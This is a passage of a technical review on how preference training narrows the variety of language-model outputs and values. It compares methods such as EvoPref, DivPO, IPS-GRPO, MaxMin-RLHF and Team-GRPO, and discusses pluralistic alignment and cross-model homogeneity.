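Over 30 runs, EvoPref had a median preference coverage of 82.5%, compared with 70.0% for ORPO, a preference-training method that needs no reference model. EvoPref's collapse rate was 11.0%, compared with 20.6% for ORPO. The two methods scored almost the same on a general test of preference judgments, at 75.5% and 75.0%.

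Preference coverage, one of the two diversity measures, is the share of 50 groups of prompts on which accuracy exceeds 60%. It therefore measures competence across many kinds of prompt, and a model could score 100% while always giving the same answer to each question. The collapse rate, the share of prompts with over 90% template similarity, comes closer to measuring repeated responses.

The comparison is also between one ORPO model and an archive averaging 187 adapters. Guo and colleagues trained both methods for 48 GPU-hours, but they don't explain how they combined the adapters into one coverage score. If a group of prompts counts as covered when any adapter passes, more adapters will raise the score even without better training. For example, if 20 adapters each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 88% of the time.

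Other results from the same experiments suggest that the size of the archive matters. An evolutionary method that returns one model reached 72.5% coverage, only slightly above ORPO, and EvoPref without its archive reached 71.2%. These results could mean that the archive preserves useful variety, or simply that a larger collection covers more. Random search scored 68.8%, above DPO's 67.1%, so a high coverage score doesn't necessarily mean that preference training succeeded.

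The theoretical support is weaker than Guo and colleagues suggest. They say their formula for expected coverage predicts about 80% for their settings, close to the measured result, but substituting the values they give produces $1-e^{-0.4}$, or about 33%.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), the first author's doctoral thesis, gives a fairer comparison. It uses the name EvoPref for a different experiment, with Llama-3-8B as the base model, 200 generations and two objectives, reward and behavioural difference. It measures coverage as the share of cells filled in a 75-cell grid of behaviours. The headline figures of 82.5% and 81.7% are similar but measure different things, so the second doesn't replicate the first.

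| Method in the thesis | Coverage | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 34.7% | 0.88 |
| 28 DPO models with different random seeds | 54.3% | 0.86 |
| EvoPref, 28 adapters | 81.7% | 0.83 |

Training 28 DPO models instead of one accounts for about 20 points of the 47-point gap. The other 27 points are some evidence that selecting for difference helped. But EvoPref selected for distance in a behavioural space, while the DPO models differed only in their random seeds. A stronger test would train the DPO models with different data or objectives, and also compare one EvoPref adapter with one DPO model.

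Whether an archive should count as one system depends on how people will use it. If a provider can send each request to a suitable adapter, comparing the whole archive with one model is reasonable. Guo estimates that switching adapters adds about 8% to the response time. If every user gets the same adapter, they don't benefit from the variety in the rest of the archive. Training one adapter doesn't change the others, so separate adapters give modes some of the isolation that island models provide.

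### Rewarding the wrong kind of variety

More variety helps only if there are enough good responses to choose from. Gai and colleagues illustrate this by adding to GRPO an entropy bonus that does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
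| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The bonus hurt when problems had few solutions and helped when they had many. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because when a problem has only one or two correct solutions, most of the extra variety must be errors. Pan and colleagues similarly remove the entropy term for incorrect responses when they train on fresh samples.

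IPS-GRPO has a different problem when rewards are graded. Suppose one excellent suggestion earns 1 and 100 mediocre ones earn 0.1 each. A reward-proportional policy gives the excellent suggestion only 9% of the probability, because the mediocre ones have a total reward of 10. Squaring the rewards would raise its share to 50%, but would also magnify small differences between good suggestions.

Judging mistakes matter more when training favours rare responses. Suppose DivPO samples 100 responses, half of them poor, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the poor ones. The chance that at least one poor response enters the high-scoring set is then 64%. If it is more unusual than all the good ones, DivPO selects it as the preferred response. IPS-GRPO would also give such a mistake an unusually large reward. A strict quality threshold reduces this risk but may also exclude good ideas that are unfamiliar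 to the judge.

### Deciding which responses are alike

Every method needs a rule for deciding when two responses are the same kind, and choosing that rule is as difficult as choosing the radius in fitness sharing. The choice is easy in HypoSpace because a program can compare the answers. Exact matching fails in ordinary conversation, where all 64 responses in a group may have different wording. Each response then has a frequency of 1/64, so IPS-GRPO multiplies every reward by the same number. GRPO's normalization removes that number, which makes the training identical to ordinary GRPO.

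Matching can also be too broad. If the outcome is the final answer to a mathematics problem, an algebraic solution and a diagram count as the same outcome. All correct responses again get the same scaled reward, so IPS-GRPO does nothing to keep both methods.

MARA, SPL and differential smoothing avoid explicit matching because they use the probabilities of complete texts. But these probabilities depend on wording and length as well as on the idea. If one suggestion has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, a policy that gives every text equal probability makes the first suggestion 99% of the time. A response may also get a larger bonus for being long.

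DivPO's diversity measures can favour short responses. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) applied DivPO's selection rule to five-sentence stories, using entropy to measure diversity. The preferred stories were on average about 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so a model trained on these pairs with DPO could learn to write shorter stories instead of more varied ones. Their own method requires the two stories in a pair to differ in length by no more than five words, but it doesn't ensure that they differ in plot or viewpoint.

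Ko and colleagues wrote separate rules for each benchmark to decide which sequences of actions counted as the same strategy. This works when researchers understand the task well, but such rules are hard to write for open-ended advice or fiction. Asking a language model to compare responses is more flexible, but checking every pair in a group of 64 takes 2,016 comparisons, and the model may overlook the same differences as the judge that supplies the rewards.

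*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 study of creative writing, found that variety in stories' emotional arcs and types of opening still collapsed in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Other researchers had judged such training by differences in words or embeddings, which can remain large even when every story follows the same pattern. For example, one story might be about a sailor and another about a surgeon, yet both could open with a description of the weather and move from loss to hope.

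The ban on duplicate strings fails on TwoMax in much the same way, because it still allows near copies. But the cause may be partly different in fiction. The two peaks of TwoMax are equally good, whereas the study's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies hidden preferences for certain story patterns. If the judge consistently favours hopeful endings, a better similarity measure alone won't keep sad ones. Training would also need a quality threshold that good sad stories can pass, and a way to treat differences in emotional arc as worth keeping.

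## Diversity of values and viewpoints in a model's answers

A model that stops suggesting baking bread costs its users little. A model that stops voicing a religious or political outlook costs more, because people disagree about such matters for reasons that better training data won't settle. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems serve people with different values instead of fitting everyone to an average preference. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it:

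- Overton pluralism means that one answer sets out all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
- Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully adopts a particular view, value or role on request.
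- Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Take the question "Should voting be compulsory?", and suppose that 70% of a population say yes and 30% say no.

| What the model does | Variety between samples | Overton pluralism | Distributional pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always explains the case for and the case against | Very low | Yes | No |
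| Argues for yes in 70% of samples and for no in 30% | High | No | Yes |
| Always argues for yes | Very low | No | No |

The model in the top row would score poorly on every measure of diversity among answers to the same prompt, but only its answers explain to each user why people disagree. The table has no column for steerable pluralism because default answers don't reveal it. A model that always argues for yes by default might still write an excellent case against compulsory voting when asked.

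Diversity collapse therefore damages distributional pluralism directly and the other two forms only sometimes. Ordinary training may even favour Overton pluralism, since long chatbot answers typically mention several perspectives already, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately trains a single small model to do this. However, people tend to prefer assertive answers, and Sorensen and colleagues expect this preference to work against balanced ones.

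Post-training seems to reduce steerability. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, gave models examples from one source, such as a person's survey answers, and had them predict the next item. Across 76 comparisons in three model families, the developers' post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On ordinary capability tests in the same format, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24.

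The match with public opinion worsened more. On GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions from many countries, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between Gemma 3 12B's answers and people's rose from 0.094 to 0.270, where zero is a perfect match. The divergence rose in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven datasets. These tests compare base models with finished ones, so they can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the fine-tuning before it.

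### Three ways to lose a minority view

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 30% want the religious reply. If the model almost never writes one, labellers can't choose it. If the model writes both kinds and everyone votes, a single reward records only that the religious reply usually loses, and training with a low β (a weak KL penalty) then makes the model give the secular reply almost every time. If only 5% of the labellers are religious, the votes will also understate how many people want the religious reply.

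On-policy emphasis contributes to the first of these problems, the missing comparisons. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses that expressed different values. The values varied along two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. People spread widely over both scales. The English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side, in a region that contained 41% of the people's scores. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If the chance were the same for every prompt, about 4% of single responses would express traditional values, and only about 8% of the pairs in online DPO would contain such a response.

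They then tested whether models could learn each set of values from such data. A judge model always preferred whichever response was closer to one chosen value. In its judgement, Llama models fine-tuned on ordinary samples from a single model beat their original versions only about half the time. Samples from 21 models gave much the same result. But win rates rose to roughly 70–90% when the samples came from one model told to write four responses together that "represent diverse values".

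This is good evidence that missing comparisons matter in their own right. The judge applied one value consistently, so neither averaging nor an unrepresentative group of labellers can explain the failure. It also shows that off-policy data does not help if the other models have the same tendencies. The remedy was to ask for different responses. The model rarely gives those responses without being asked for them, so exact likelihood weights could undo much of the remedy's effect, though WPO's milder practical weights probably would not.

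When labellers are unrepresentative, the remedy is instead to recruit other people. Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness dataset has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 people. Zhang and colleagues' dataset has about 233,000 from 3,603 people in five countries, with subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

### What averaging does to a minority

Even with representative labellers and varied responses, one reward for everyone favours large groups. Suppose a group makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the labellers and prefers response A to response B with probability $p_u$, while everyone else prefers A with probability $p_v$. The pooled preference $p$ then differs from the group's own by

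$$p-p_u=(1-\eta_u)(p_v-p_u).$$

If 80% of labellers choose the secular reply 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 10% of the time, the pooled rate is 74%. That is 16 percentage points below the majority's rate and 64 above the minority's.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use this gap to prove an impossibility theorem. It sets a minimum on how far a policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of the best policy for a given group, and this minimum is larger for groups that are small or have distinctive preferences. The theorem rules out serving every group optimally with one reward. The difficulty also arises outside RLHF, because no policy can be best for two groups that want opposite replies to the same message unless it has information about who is asking.

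Their alternative is to help whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The method requires the number of groups to be specified in advance, but not the groups themselves. It assigns each labeller to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each reward model to its labellers, and repeats until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, each update then raises the reward of whichever group's reward is currently lowest.

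Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 to simulate the labellers. When majority labellers outnumbered minority labellers ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The table gives win rates against the starting model, judged by the standards of the group in the minority in the skewed data.

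| Training | Groups 1 | Groups 2 | Groups 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Max-min | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

The max-min method appears to have learned its rewards from equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Its advantage there is 2 to 8 points, but with 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The harm from skewed data is therefore clearer than the benefit of the max-min objective.

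Max-min training doesn't reliably preserve diversity either. Suppose each of two groups gets a reward of 1 from its favourite reply and 0 from the other's. With a neutral reference model, the best policy gives each reply half of the time, even if one group is nine times larger. Now suppose there is also a bland compromise that earns 0.6 from both groups. At a low β, the best policy loses almost all its variety and nearly always gives the compromise, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 that each group gets on average from the even split.

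*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) preserves disagreement among labellers by fitting a small set of reward functions. For each pair of responses, the share of functions that score a response higher should match the share of labellers who prefer it. If 30% of labellers prefer a religious reply, about 30% of the functions should score it higher. Each function is then used to train a separate policy, so a developer still has to decide which users get which policy.

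### Training for a spread of opinion

Distributional pluralism gives training an explicit target, and recent work has pursued it directly. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* shows how easily the attempt can go wrong. Let $t(y)$ be the share of people who give answer $y$. A natural reward for response $k$ in a group of $K$ samples is

$$r_k=2\,t(y_k)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}\mathbf{1}[y_j=y_k],$$

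which favours popular answers but penalises repeating another sample. The average of this reward is highest when the policy matches $t$ exactly.

GRPO doesn't reach that point, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward. In a group of two, a repeated answer lowers both rewards equally, so the penalty cancels out. If the answers differ, neither is penalised and the more popular one gets the higher reward. The table applies the work's formula to a question that splits people 60%, 30% and 10%, using GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation.

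| Training | Majority answer | Second answer | Least common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO, any group size | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Team-GRPO, the proposed correction, credits each response with the change it makes to the whole group's reward. On GlobalOpinionQA, with a 9-billion-parameter model and two samples per question, the untrained model's squared error against human opinion was 0.20. The error was 0.49 after training with GRPO and 0.08 after training with Team-GRPO. Both methods trained on the model's own samples, so a model trained on-policy can keep minority answers when the update credits them properly.

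Supervised training can also work. For Spectrum Tuning, the researchers assembled more than 90 tasks with varied outputs, fine-tuned base models on some of them and kept the others for testing. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists several outputs from the same source, in random order. On new datasets, the tuned models matched the target distribution better than the base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. However, they generally did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on standard capability tests.

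Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on answers to American opinion surveys. On unseen questions, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. The best single temperature setting lowered the distance only to 0.17, because temperature can't correct a model that ranks the answers in the wrong order. Side effects of training were hard to predict. For example, a model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

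Some methods need no opinion data for training. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) prompts models with generated personas and perspectives, and its estimates of opinion were 8% to 26% closer to survey results than those of an earlier method that combines several community-specific models. However, a model that estimates opinions accurately won't necessarily give answers in the same proportions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) treats sampling as a separate skill and trains models to draw answers at the probabilities stated in the prompt.

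### Whether different models give the same answers

People could recover some variety by using several models if different models tended to give different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average embedding similarity between answers exceeded 0.8, while random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a social media page.

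That comparison overstates the similarity. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed many of the original answers and found that answers to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so an effect remains.

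In the most famous example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two visible groups, rivers and weavers. But in Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers used a river and the rest were scattered over many other images. This is still strong concentration, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

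Jiang and colleagues do not establish why different models give similar answers. Drift alone would probably lead separate models to favour different answers, so the similarity suggests a shared influence, such as common training data, common judges or training on one another's text. On-policy training could then amplify the same initial tendency in each model.

The human ratings in the same study are more relevant to preference training. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs. Reward models agreed less with people's average ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. If a reward model scores one answer above another that people like equally well, training on those scores can lead the model to stop giving the lower-scored answer.

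### The case for consistency

Many users would be right to object to more variety. Someone who asks about a drug interaction on Monday and again on Friday should get the same answer. A company that uses a model for customer support needs it to apply one refund policy, and Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap itself lists customer support as a setting where random variation is unwelcome. The roadmap also notes that models often give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this affects users' later judgments. It is hard to trust a model that defends a moral position in one conversation and attacks it in the next without mentioning the disagreement.

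Variety in a model's answers can also be error. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that high entropy may reflect uncertainty rather than any human viewpoint. An accurate copy of public opinion would also include common misconceptions and prejudices.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types, each with its own definition of a useful difference between answers. For a question with one correct answer, no difference is useful. Solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in method but not in result, while stories should differ in plot or setting and not just in vocabulary. In a small study of 105 pairs of answers, the ratings of language-model judges that used these definitions had a correlation of at least 0.90 with people's views on which answers meaningfully differed, compared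 with about 0.8 for embedding distance.

### What should vary, and what niching can decide

Variety between samples is most useful when a user wants options or when many people would otherwise get the same idea, as with gift suggestions, story plots and research hypotheses. Facts, arithmetic and honesty shouldn't vary between samples or users.

Values are harder to handle, because random variation represents people poorly. In the population that splits 70 to 30 on compulsory voting, a model that always argues for yes agrees with 70% of its users. A model that matches the split without knowing who is asking agrees with only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In the minority, 30% now hear their own view instead of none, but the model doesn't direct the minority answer to the people who hold it. Distributional pluralism makes sense for simulating a survey. For someone who wants help thinking about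 the question, an answer that explains both sides seems better, and it can be the same for everyone.

Tone, reading level and religious framing should mostly vary between users but stay stable for each user. A grieving person who has mentioned their faith shouldn't receive a prayer in one reply and a purely secular checklist in the next. This requires a steerable model and some care in how it infers what a user wants. Sorensen and colleagues warn in their roadmap that broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes.

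Niching can protect whatever groups a developer defines, but the developer still has to decide which groups deserve protection. Fitness sharing needs a measure of similarity, and a measure based on topic would treat arguments for and against compulsory voting as near-duplicates. Fitness sharing also needs a fitness score, which already contains a judgment about which views are reasonable.

Niching also can't set the right share of answers for each view. If two views earn equal rewards, fitness sharing gives each of them half of the answers, whether 50% or 2% of people hold the second one. For a scientific question with a near-consensus, that would be false balance. Soft preference learning flattens the distribution without using data on any population's views. The reward for GlobalOpinionQA avoids this only because it takes its shares from a survey, while its penalty for repeated answers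 serves the same purpose as niching. Someone still has to choose whose survey to use, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) observes that researchers who compare models with public opinion don't argue that the distribution of public opinion is neutral.
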